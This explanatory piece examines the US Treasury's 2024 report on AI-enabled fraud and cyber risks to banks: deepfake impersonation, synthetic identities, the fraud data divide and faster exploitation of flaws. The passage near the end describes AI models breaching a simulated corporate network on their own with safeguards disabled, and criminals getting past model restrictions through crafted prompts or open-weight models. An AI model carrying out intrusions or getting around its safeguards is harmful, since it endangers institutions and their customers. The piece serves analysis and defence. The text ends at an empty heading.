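# The US Treasury's 2024 report on AI-enabled fraud and cyber threats to financial institutions

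## Who wrote the report, what it rests on and why it worried about small banks

On 27 March 2024 the United States Department of the Treasury published *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), a report of about 50 pages. It covers criminals' use of AI against banks and their customers, attacks on the AI systems that banks run, and banks' use of AI to catch fraud. It also covers the rules that already apply, good practices and ten next steps. Much of the concern is with generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio, video or code modelled on the data it was trained on. In the accompanying press release, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* (2024), the department wrote that it was imposing no requirements and neither endorsing nor discouraging the use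 of AI.

President Biden ordered the report in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order set AI tasks for agencies across the government and gave Treasury 150 days to publish a report on "best practices for financial institutions to manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks". Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection (OCCIP) led the work, and the department published the report on 27 March 2024, one day before the deadline. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

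Todd Conklin was Treasury's deputy assistant secretary for cybersecurity and its chief AI officer. According to ExecutiveGov, he was a Secret Service investigator before joining the department in 2010 to work on sanctions, and he later served as a chief data officer. By February 2026 other people held both posts. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* lists Cory Wilson as deputy assistant secretary for cybersecurity, and its *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* lists Paras Malik as chief AI officer.

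### Forty-two interviews

Treasury's staff had five months to prepare the report and spent much of that time talking to people. They held 42 in-depth interviews in late 2023, joined discussions organised by an industry body and read published studies. They did not run their own survey, collect incident records or test systems.

U.S. Treasury listed the participants in an annex. Sorted roughly by type, they are:

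| Type of participant | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks and financial groups | 11 | Ally, Bank of America, Capital One, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, PNC, TIAA, Truist, U.S. Bank, Wells Fargo |
| Technology, security, data and consulting firms | 13 | Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Bitsight, Darktrace Federal, DXC, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Moody's, NVIDIA, Oliver Wyman, Quantexa, Trail of Bits |
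| Banking software, payment and settlement companies | 4 | FIS, Fiserv, Mastercard, Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation |
| Trade associations and industry bodies | 6 | American Bankers Association, Bank Policy Institute, FS-ISAC, FSSCC research committee, International Institute of Finance, SIFMA |
| Small banks and credit unions | 5 | Chesapeake Bank, Lewis & Clark Bank, Northwest Preferred Federal Credit Union, Optus Bank, Passumpsic Bank |
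| Government agencies and a research group | 3 | FinCEN, NIST, FinRegLab |

Large banks and companies that sell technology, security or advice make up more than half of the participants listed in the annex. Some of these companies sell products that become more valuable as the threat grows, so readers have reason to want numbers alongside their testimony, though not to disbelieve it. The annex is headed "External Participants" but includes the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. It does not list any consumer organisation or the FBI, whose fraud figures Treasury cited.

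Treasury wrote that its observations reflect participants' "perception of the state of AI" and are "not intended as an authoritative assessment of actual AI usage or terminology". Participants could not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant, so when two banks both told Treasury that they used AI against fraud, one may have meant a statistical model it had run for a decade and the other a chatbot it was piloting. The interviews are decent evidence of the threats security teams were dealing with in late 2023, which participants said were mostly social engineering and identity spoofing, but nobody was counting incidents, so they are poor evidence of how often attacks happened.

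The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), a body of trade associations, market utilities and the most critical financial firms, published its own paper in February 2024, and Treasury attached it as an annex. The paper is not independent of Treasury's evidence, because the FSSCC committee that wrote it was one of the 42 interview participants and had organised its discussions to inform Treasury. The paper is also partly advocacy. The committee asks regulators for a more flexible approach and warns that regulatory uncertainty slows the deployment of new tools. It credits AI fraud detection with "transformative results" but gives no figure, and it concedes in passing that overall levels of malicious activity "might appear static".

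Treasury gave dollar amounts for a few individual cases that involved AI, but its broad loss figures come from published studies, and none of them separates out the losses that AI caused. It cited IBM's estimate that the average data breach, counting every kind, cost $4.45 million in 2023. It also cited a forecast by Juniper Research, a market-research firm, that cumulative losses from online payment fraud would pass $362 billion by 2028. Its figure for business email compromise, a scam in which criminals break into or imitate a company's email to redirect its payments, was the FBI's total of more than $50 billion in cumulative losses through the end of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, so nearly all of those losses came before criminals had easy access to a capable text generator.

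Treasury listed these figures under a general heading on trends and did not claim that they measured AI's effect. They do show that the stakes are high, since a 10% rise in losses from business email compromise on that scale would add $5 billion. But they don't show whether AI has caused such a rise. In the IBM study, companies that used AI and automation to detect risks reported lower breach costs and found breaches sooner, though such companies may simply be better run. Newer totals don't isolate AI's effect either. American consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from about $12 billion the year before, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, but that total includes fraud of every kind.

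Debevoise, a law firm that had hosted Conklin to discuss the report, called it a "digest" of what industry participants had shared, in *Treasury’s Report on AI (Part 1)* (2024). Debevoise's *Treasury’s Report on AI (Part 2)* (2024) said that Treasury "did not break new ground" on AI-enabled threats but had supplied a "helpful inventory of risks". Both judgments seem right, but the lack of novelty is not much of a failing. The president had asked for best practices within 150 days, and a list of known risks with advice attached is about what such a request should produce. A more practical complaint is that the report barely ranks the risks. A bank setting next year's security budget needs to know which threats are common and which are hypothetical, and Treasury could establish this only roughly from its interviews.

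Debevoise's remark about new ground concerned only the threats. Treasury collected views on the position of small banks and also made an argument about it.

### The argument about small banks

According to Treasury, AI models that detect fraud need records of past fraud to learn from. Large banks have many such records and small banks have few. Treasury called this difference the "fraud data divide", and noted that banks do little to share their records. It reasoned that large banks would therefore get better at blocking fraud, and that the criminals they turn away would look for weaker targets, often small banks. Several interviewees saw a risk that this would lead small institutions to merge into large ones.

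A fraud-detection model typically trains on past transactions that investigators have labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and it learns patterns that tend to accompany fraud, such as a new payee or an unfamiliar device. Fraud is rare, so a small bank has few fraudulent examples to train on. If one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, to take an illustrative figure, a bank that processes a billion payments a year would collect 100,000 examples, while one that processes a million would collect 100. Those 100 would be spread over several types of fraud, leaving very little to learn from about any one of them. The Treasury wrote that accuracy "correlates directly" with the scale, variety and quality of the data. It offered no study to support this, but as a rough generalisation it is standard statistics.

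A small bank doesn't necessarily need records of its own, because it can buy a model instead. Small banks generally run on software from a core provider, a company that supplies the main account and transaction systems for many banks, and a core provider could in principle train one model on all of its customers' transactions. Small institutions told Treasury that they already relied entirely on outside suppliers for this kind of capability. The relevant comparison is therefore between a large bank's model and a vendor's, but Treasury gave no information about how good the vendors' models are. This seems like the weakest point in the argument. Buying a model does have drawbacks. Some small institutions reported trouble getting even their own data out of their core providers, and a bank that buys a model has less control over how it is tested.

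Large banks certainly have more data, but it is less clear how much it has helped them. The main evidence comes from one large firm, which Treasury did not name. The firm had trained models entirely on its own historical records and estimated that they had reduced fraud activity by 50%. It gave no period or baseline for this estimate and did not indicate which types of fraud it covered. Even if the estimate is accurate, it compares the firm only with its own past, not with small banks over the same years. It also doesn't separate the effect of having more data from the effect of having more money. Another obstacle for small banks is staffing, since one firm told Treasury that about 400 of its employees worked on AI systems for fraud prevention, and a community bank with the same data would not have that many people to do the work.

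The claim that banks share little fraud data is the best-supported step in the report's argument. Banks routinely warn each other about cyber threats through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which has existed since 1999, but the U.S. Treasury found no clearinghouse for fraud data that worked quickly and served institutions of every size. Most of the financial institutions it spoke to wanted better collaboration. The American Bankers Association (ABA) was already building an exchange aimed specifically at smaller institutions, which suggests that no adequate one existed. Sharing fraud records is legally risky for banks because the records contain customers' transaction histories, so negligence may not explain the lack of sharing, although American Banker's headline, *Treasury accuses banks of 'insufficient data sharing' on fraud*, makes it sound that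 way.

The last step in the argument, that blocked fraud moves to small banks, is the least certain. Treasury predicted that it "would likely shift to more vulnerable corners of the sector" but offered no measurements. The prediction is reasonable, since a fraudster blocked at one bank has an incentive to try another. But the fraudster could also try a different fraud against the same large bank, which has far more customers to target. One way to test the prediction would be to compare fraud losses per dollar of payments at large and small banks, before and after the large ones adopted their models, but Treasury published no losses by bank size. Only five small institutions took part in the interviews, so there is also the least testimony from the banks Treasury expected to be harmed.

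Conklin raised similar concerns at an ABA event in April 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury official*. He told reporters that the sector had done "very well" at narrowing the gap in cybersecurity between large and small lenders, but he saw a problem with fraud. He had seen a "significant reduction" in fraud at some of the largest institutions thanks to AI, and he wanted the smallest to have "the same advantage from a defensive perspective". He gave no numbers, and he may well have been drawing on the same conversations as the report. He also put some of the responsibility on core providers, several of which had joined Treasury's discussions with the FSSCC. At the same event, Paul Benda of the ABA, then the FSSCC's vice chair, said that smaller banks lack "the same volume of data" from which to build their detection systems.

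By June, Treasury had opened a public request for information on AI in finance, and Conklin was urging bankers at a Seattle conference to reply, "especially our smallest institutions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Department AI chief encourages bank feedback on the technology* (2024). The request drew more than 100 responses, according to Debevoise's *Treasury’s Post-2024 RFI Report on AI in Financial Services* (2025), but it covered AI adoption, risk and policy in general, not just fraud. The same week, Conklin gave a different reason to care about small organisations. In the notes to a podcast, McCrary Institute's *Treasury’s Cyber Defenses and AI Future with Todd Conklin* (2024), he mentions an incident his team had been analysing, in which a "small entity had an outsized impact". The notes don't identify the entity, which may not have been a bank. But if damage at a small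 firm can spread to large ones, large banks have a selfish reason to help small ones, whether or not fraudsters are shifting to smaller targets.

### What Treasury did about it

Nearly two years after the report, Treasury began to publish advice aimed at smaller institutions. In February 2026 it announced six AI resources from a joint group of regulators and financial firms. In Treasury's announcement, Wilson described them as help for "particularly small and mid-sized institutions". The first two came out on 19 February, and ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) notes that both are non-binding. One is a glossary of AI terms, and the other adapts for finance the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The remaining four followed by late March. ABA Banking Journal's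 *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) says they cover identity checks, explainability, labels that document data quality, and AI-enhanced fraud.

Several of these closely match the next steps Treasury set out in 2024. It called then for a common vocabulary, a financial version of the NIST framework and "nutrition labels" for training data, and it got all three. They will be useful to a community bank compliance officer who would otherwise have started from scratch. Following all of this advice does not give a small bank more fraud records, though. The resource on fraud deals with staff awareness, incident response and controls, including how to respond to deepfakes (AI-generated audio, video or imagery that imitates a real person).

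Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets financial institutions exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing with some protection from lawsuits. On 12 June 2026, FinCEN issued guidance stating that they may do the same for suspected fraud, the U.S. Treasury announced. The guidance lists examples of what banks can exchange, including surveillance footage, IP addresses, logins from places far apart, and newly added payees who soon receive large transfers. Sharing helps because a victim at one bank often sends money to a "mule" account at another, which the scammer uses to move it on, and neither bank can see the whole pattern alone. According to American Banker, a bank needs only to suspect that the activity involves fraud and does not have to find laundered proceeds first.

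The protection has limits. Banks must register with FinCEN before sharing information, they still may not reveal the suspicious activity reports they file with the government, and a later administration could rewrite the guidance. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at a federal bank regulator, told American Banker that the statute protects sharing about money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud as such, and that no court has tested FinCEN's broader interpretation. He also considered the guidance "largely consistent" with FinCEN's earlier position. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) reminds banks that participation remains voluntary. It attributes FinCEN's guidance to industry feedback on a June 2025 request for comment about payments fraud, so the guidance's connection to the 2024 report is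 weak at best.

Two banks that compare notes on a mule account may stop a particular theft, but training a detection model takes a large pool of labelled cases. In 2024, U.S. Treasury suggested that the government might contribute its historical fraud reports to such a pool. The June 2026 guidance may make banks less nervous about contributing to a pool, but it does not create one. At a Treasury roundtable in April 2026, participants were still asking for more feedback from suspicious activity reports to improve their AI models, according to the readout from U.S. Treasury (2026). Some also spoke of the benefits of sandboxes, protected environments where smaller firms could experiment with AI. Benda had asked for sandboxes two years earlier.

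## Phishing, impersonation and false identities

Most of the bank representatives whom the U.S. Treasury interviewed said that successful attacks had so far been mainly "social engineering and identity spoofing". Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, access or information, and identity spoofing means posing as someone else. Both are existing kinds of fraud that exploit trust rather than flaws in software. It is not quite clear whether the representatives meant all attacks or only those that used AI.

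Generative AI can help a fraudster write a persuasive message, imitate a real person, or invent a false identity. An imitation has to fool a colleague, a relative or a bank's identity check, while a false identity has to get through account opening and then look like a good credit risk for months.

### Tailored messages

A phishing email poses as a message from someone the reader trusts and asks for a password, a click or a payment. It has to get past a spam filter, the reader's suspicion and, if it asks a company for money, any approvals the company requires. Fraudsters used to choose between sending one clumsy message to a million people and spending hours on a good one to a single finance manager. A language model saves most of that time because it can turn a target's public posts into a plausible email within seconds, in any major language, and then answer the replies.

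Treasury reported that financial institutions had seen sophisticated social engineering grow in "scope and scale", but it gave no count. It wrote that AI helps fraudsters pose more realistically as people of other backgrounds, languages and genders, and tailor attacks to high-value customers using their social media posts. The FSSCC paper in the annex mentions WormGPT, a modified open-source model that criminals use to get around the usual restrictions. It also mentions phishing emails with fewer typos and better formatting, which make bad spelling a much less useful warning sign. AI can produce a copy of a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. Treasury added that attackers could make an attack more effective by running a disinformation campaign alongside it.

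All of this is plausible but very hard to measure, because a fluent email looks the same whether a model or a competent person wrote it. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. According to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), the FBI says AI helps these criminals quickly produce official-sounding emails that mimic executives. But the $3 billion also includes thefts by people who wrote their emails without AI. The best defence, which has changed less than the emails, is for staff to phone a supplier on a number they already hold before changing its bank details. This works almost regardless of how convincing the email is.

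### Imitating a real person

In 2019, criminals reportedly used AI-generated audio to imitate a company's chief executive, in what Treasury called one of the earliest documented cases. They asked a subsidiary in the United Kingdom to transfer money to a supplier, and it sent about $243,000. The criminals tried to get another payment but could not convince the victims again.

The loss in the report's other case was a hundred times larger. It became public in early 2024 that an employee in a multinational's Hong Kong office had transferred HK$200 million, about $25 million, after video calls with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said that everyone on the calls except the victim was fake, according to a South China Morning Post report quoted by Fortune (2024). The scammers had created the fake participants from publicly available video and other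 footage. In *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr (2025) identified the firm as Arup, a British engineering and architecture company.

Barr said that criminals can copy a person's phrasing, tone and inflection from a short audio sample. For video, he described generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Training them against each other improves both. Many newer generators instead start from random noise and remove it step by step. Without these tools, posing as a chief executive on the phone took a gifted mimic, and doing so on a video call with several familiar colleagues was close to impossible.

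In both thefts, the criminals deceived an employee of the victim company, so a bank that checked that employee's identity perfectly could still have sent the money. A check inside the company would have been more useful. Barr described an attempt on Ferrari in which the caller imitated the chief executive down to his southern Italian accent. The Ferrari executive who took the call exposed the fraud by asking a personal question that only the real chief executive could answer. This defence takes little effort, but it only works if the person taking the call is willing to question their boss.

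Listening more carefully would probably not have helped much. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a real voice and its AI copy for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, which is not far above chance. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested people on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. They did worse than chance and often took real people for machines. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, all of which current systems can reproduce.

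Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments for *VIPBench* from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings drawn from 100 public figures and decided whether each pair came from the same person. When a pair consisted of a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be different people in 41% of responses. The increase from the earlier result of about 20% does not mean that people are improving, because the two experiments used different recordings and tasks. Some of the 41% may not reflect detection, since listeners can also mistake two genuine recordings of one speaker for two people. A clone that passes 59% of the time is good enough for a criminal who can call many victims.

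These experiments may understate how well a close colleague or a spouse can detect a cloned voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used voices that its listeners did not know, and it cautions that people may be much better at recognising a fake of someone close to them. That would help families more than an employee who has heard the chief executive speak only twice.

Training people to tell AI-generated voices from real ones has had little success. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) found modest gains from teaching listeners which cues to notice. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it. Training staff to hang up and call back seems a better use of the time, because it does not require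 them to recognize a fake voice.

### What a bank can accept as proof

Banks also face the risk of impersonation when a customer calls or logs in. Treasury noted that the sector regarded biometrics, including voice and video recognition and behavioural patterns such as keystrokes, as the best authentication methods. It argued that AI can imitate all of them, and that even a live video conversation with a known client may no longer be enough to verify the client's identity.

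A voice or face is not a secret, so a fraudster who can use public recordings to generate a close enough match to the pattern a bank has stored will pass its check. The Hong Kong theft and the listening experiments make this worry reasonable for voice and video, although they show that AI can fool people and provide little evidence of how often it fools a bank's software. The claim about keystrokes seems the weakest. To copy a person's typing rhythm, a criminal would generally need a record of that person typing, which is harder to find online than a speech or an interview, and Treasury gave no example of anyone doing it.

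Treasury suggested that banks move towards verifying customers by something they hold, such as a hardware security key, a passkey in an app, or a digital identity token that the bank delivers through a separate channel. It noted that these options cost more but give better assurance than codes sent by text message, which NIST had recommended phasing out years earlier. It also advised banks to be wary of turning off checks that run in the background, such as those on a customer's location and device.

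To set up a passkey, the customer's device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the bank the public one. At login, the bank sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. The device never sends the private key to the bank, so a criminal can't collect it on a phone call or copy it from a video. The device also ties each passkey to the real bank's web address, so a fake copy of the site gets nothing it can use. Passkeys are therefore a good defense against both password phishing and cloned voices.

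Passkeys don't solve the problem of lost phones. If a bank restores a customer's access after a convincing call to the help desk, it is again relying on a voice. Passkeys also don't help when the real customer has been deceived into paying, as in Hong Kong. For those cases, Barr recommended that customers verify unusual requests through a separate channel, and that banks examine who is receiving large or unusual transfers as well as who is sending them.

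Barr also wanted banks to use more facial recognition, voice analysis and behavioural biometrics. This can be reconciled with Treasury's doubt that a matching voice proves identity, because Barr wanted software to look for signs of fakery too subtle for a person to notice and then send the transaction for further checks. A bank can sensibly treat a suspicious voice as a reason to stop a payment without treating a good match as a reason to approve one. Barr acknowledged that this adds friction, and that the customers most exposed to deepfakes, those with the largest digital presence, may also be the ones who least want to be slowed down.

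### Invented people

A synthetic identity is a fictitious person, usually assembled from several real people's details. A fraudster might combine one person's Social Security number with another's address, open an account, and behave like an ordinary customer to build a credit record. Once the invented customer qualifies for a large loan, the fraudster takes the money and disappears.

A fraudster using a false identity must first pass the identity check at account opening. Treasury described remote checks as a digitised patchwork of largely paper-based government documents, so the fraudster needs a convincing image of a document and often a matching face. Generative AI makes both easier to produce. It does less to shorten the time needed to build a credit history, though it may let one criminal manage many invented customers at once. In the longer term, Treasury hoped for secure digital credentials.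 It was following government work on mobile driver's licences and on tests of software that detects fake documents and matches selfies.

Treasury's figures on false identities are much weaker evidence about AI than they first appear. Early in the report, Treasury wrote that synthetic identity fraud costs financial institutions more than $6 billion per year. Later in the report, it traced the number to an analysis by the consultancy Auriemma Group, which put the cost to US lenders at $6 billion, or 20% of credit losses, in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. The estimate therefore cannot show that AI made the fraud worse. It does show that the fraud was already large without generative AI, and it might serve as a baseline if anyone repeated the analysis.

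A Wakefield Research survey published in October 2023 found that 87% of the companies surveyed had extended credit to synthetic customers, and that synthetic identity fraud had risen by 17% in two years. Deduce, which sells protection against identity fraud, commissioned the survey. A lender with one fake customer counts towards the 87% the same as a lender with thousands, so it measures how widespread the problem is but not how big. Treasury acknowledged that the researchers could not tie the 17% rise to AI. A strong link is unlikely because ChatGPT was available for less than half of the two years, and fraudsters must have started building credit for many of the identities that lenders caught before its release.

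In the survey, 61% of companies that had lent to synthetic customers had offered them the credit proactively. This result has little to do with AI. The invented customers looked good enough on paper for lenders to seek them out.

Treasury also cited a FinCEN analysis of the reports that financial institutions file under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. About 42% of the 3.8 million reports filed in 2021, or 1.6 million according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud may be too much for some financial companies*, concerned identity, including stolen, misused and invented identities. These reports covered $212 billion in suspicious activity, not all of which was necessarily money lost. They show how much depends on identity checks, but because they all date from 2021, they can't show how generative AI has affected those checks.

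Better evidence that criminals use AI to fake identities came eight months after the report, in a November 2024 FinCEN alert. FinCEN wrote that reports from financial institutions indicated that criminals had used generative AI to create false documents, photographs and videos to get around identity checks. Some criminals combined AI-generated images with stolen or entirely fake personal details. FinCEN had also seen a spike in reports of suspected deepfakes, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024). This confirms that criminals use the method, but the spike could also mean that banks had started looking for deepfakes.

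Fraudsters also still use older methods. In October 2026, an official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, described forged identities that came with pictures of dead people (Bracken, 2026, *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration*). The article says it has never been easier "to spin up fake identities", but gives no figures for AI's role.

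### Deepfakes and scams since the report

Many of the newer figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. In his 2025 speech, Barr said that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years. His footnote cites a press release from Signicat, a digital identity company. According to FF News' *Fraud Attempts With Deepfakes Have Increased by 2137%*, Signicat reported a 2,137% rise in deepfake fraud attempts alongside a survey of more than 1,200 people in the financial and payment sectors of seven European countries. Barr gave no starting number, and attacks could still be rare after a twentyfold rise from a very low base. Canada's banking regulator repeated the figure in a 2026 report on AI risks and credited it to Barr, as Wilson (2026) noted in *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents*.

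Wilson's headline figure of "one in four" has a similar origin. Tandem (2026), which sells compliance software and staff training to financial institutions, polled 85 finance professionals during its own webinar on deepfakes. When asked whether their organisation had experienced a suspected or confirmed deepfake, voice cloning or AI impersonation attempt, 25% said yes, 52% said no and 21% did not know. The 25% is about 21 people who had chosen to attend an event about deepfakes, and they were reporting attempts, some only suspected, rather than losses. The poll is reasonable evidence that such attempts reach ordinary banks and credit unions, but it can't support an estimate for the whole sector.

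A larger survey of anti-fraud professionals shares some of these weaknesses. In the *Study* published in March 2026 by SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, 77% of respondents said that deepfake social engineering had increased over the past two years. The respondents are well placed to notice a trend, but they reported impressions rather than counts.

FinCEN's September 2026 study uses far more data, covering 33,904 reports that institutions filed between September 2023 and December 2025. The reports involve about $12.7 billion in suspected cryptocurrency investment scams. In these scams, criminals, many of them in large compounds in Southeast Asia, pose as a romantic partner, friend or business contact and steer the victim towards a fake investment. *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* (Greig, 2026) described the $12.7 billion as stolen, but FinCEN describes it as activity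 tied to suspected scams.

Greig also reported that filings grew by nearly 11% a month. Part of that growth may have come from banks learning to recognise the scam after FinCEN issued an alert about it in 2023. Language models are an obvious tool for criminals who have to keep up hundreds of affectionate conversations, but FinCEN's announcement doesn't include a count of cases involving AI, so its figures don't show how much of the fraud AI caused.

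The FBI's figures come closest to measuring losses from AI-related fraud. Its report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. The bureau received 1,008,597 complaints that year, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Of these, 22,364 complaints "contained references to" AI, with $893 million in reported losses, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. That is about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, compared with $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall.

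The true share could be higher or lower. The FBI warned that its count may be too low, and it probably misses many cases, because victims who never realised that a voice or an email was artificial have no reason to mention AI. But a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" fund could mention AI even if the criminals never used it. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted scams would not measure the losses that AI caused, since some of the victims would have fallen for a human caller. Only the voice experiments isolate AI's effect, because the researchers knew which recordings were clones, but they tested whether people could hear the difference and did not measure financial losses.

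## Faster malware and faster discovery of software flaws

The U.S. Treasury expected generative AI to make it easier for criminals to break into banks' computers in two ways. Attackers could produce new or altered malware (software built to steal data or do damage) faster than detection tools learn to recognise it. They could also find flaws in a bank's software and exploit them before the bank had installed a fix.

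### Malware that matches no known sample

Signature-based detection spots malware by matching it against known samples. When a security company catches a new piece of malware, it records a distinctive pattern from the code and sends that pattern to its customers, whose scanners block any file that contains it. The method is quick and seldom blocks a harmless file, but someone has to catch each piece of malware first. A slightly altered version may do the same damage without containing the pattern. If a model can produce altered versions faster than security companies can catalogue them, scanners will keep missing new ones.

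Criminals were altering malware to get past scanners long before they had language models. Many of Treasury's participants expected AI's effect to be limited, at least at first, to less sophisticated malware. Treasury's only example was the copied bank website, which is a phishing tool and not really malware. Treasury also wrote that generative AI could give existing attackers complex capabilities that only the best-resourced groups had before. That is much more alarming than what the participants expected, and Treasury didn't explain the difference.

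As a partial defence, many banks were already replacing or supplementing signature matching with AI tools that look for suspicious activity. These tools can flag a program that suddenly starts encrypting thousands of files, even if nobody has seen its code before. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, so the tools tend to raise more false alarms, and a community bank may have nobody free to investigate them.

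### The race to patch

Treasury thought AI could help attackers write code, shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack (the "time-to-exploit"). It also thought attackers could find flaws sooner by using the AI tools that developers use to test their own software. Together, these changes could let attackers exploit flaws before banks install fixes.

Suppose a software supplier announces a flaw and releases a patch on the same day. A bank takes 20 days to install the patch, and attackers take 30 days to build a working exploit, so the bank is safe with 10 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the bank is exposed from day 5 to day 20. To be safe again, it has to patch within 5 days. To breach the bank while it is exposed, an attacker still has to pick it as a target and get past its other defences.

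A bank is worse off against a zero-day, a flaw that only the attacker knows about. The bank's 20 days have not started, because there is no patch to install. It stays exposed until someone else discovers the flaw, the supplier writes a patch and the bank installs it. Until then, the bank can only limit what an intruder can reach and try to detect the intrusion quickly. AI can also help defenders, because a supplier that uses it to find a flaw first can fix the flaw before any attacker knows about it.

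A 5-day patching deadline is hard for banks to meet. A large bank runs dozens of systems, including old core banking software, cloud platforms and suppliers' tools. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026), AI can scan all of these quickly for weaknesses, but the bank still has to confirm each problem, test the fix, avoid taking systems offline and show regulators that it handled the matter properly. A bad patch that stops card payments for a day could easily cost more than the flaw would have. In June 2026, Japan's banking industry was considering shutting down services pre-emptively in response to the threat, which suggests it had little confidence in patching alone.

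### Do Treasury's two judgements conflict?

Treasury wrote that attackers with AI tools would probably have the advantage "at least initially", by outpacing and outnumbering their targets. It also reported that many industry experts believed most AI-related cyber risks could be managed like other IT risks. Treasury based both judgements on its interviews and cited no incidents or measurements of AI-written malware or faster exploits. The executive summary presents the attackers' advantage as Treasury's own view, but the body of the report attributes it to "some experts from financial institutions", so the summary sounds more certain than the testimony behind it.

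The two judgements can both be true, because the first is mostly about speed and the second is about what kind of defence works. In the invented example, patching is still the right defence, but the bank does it late. A bank could accept both judgements and conclude that it needs much faster versions of the defences it already has. Treasury gave similar advice, telling institutions to counter the attackers' initial advantage by strengthening their existing risk management, considering more use of AI in their defences and sharing more information about threats.

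A bank's board could misread "like other IT risks" as "on the usual schedule". The second judgement is also weaker for zero-days, because faster patching doesn't help until a patch exists. The first judgement is hard to refute because "at least initially" has no end date, but by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check whether attackers had pulled ahead.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI. In April 2026, it had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy, the network in the later test, has stronger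 security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and its chief executive had expected it to hold out for much longer, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported. These were the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
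|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that price, an attacker with the same capability could afford to target hundreds of companies, even if most of the attacks failed.

Three test conditions made the models' task easier than a real break-in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing security team seems especially important for banks, which employ people to watch for intruders. The test shows that a model can get through good defences that nobody is monitoring, but not how often a security team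 would catch it.

Safeguards help, but criminals can get around them. Treasury noted in 2024 that researchers could get past providers' restrictions with carefully written prompts. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of such attempts to get help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though a persistent criminal can try more than once. Criminals can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In 2025 these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. The institute cautioned that open models might not repeat the larger jumps that came afterwards.

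Evidence on zero-days has also improved since Treasury's report. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On easy challenges, the rate rose from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws and got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits. These tests do not measure how many days attackers now need, but they make Treasury's guess about shorter discovery and exploitation times seem sound.

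### What attackers had actually done

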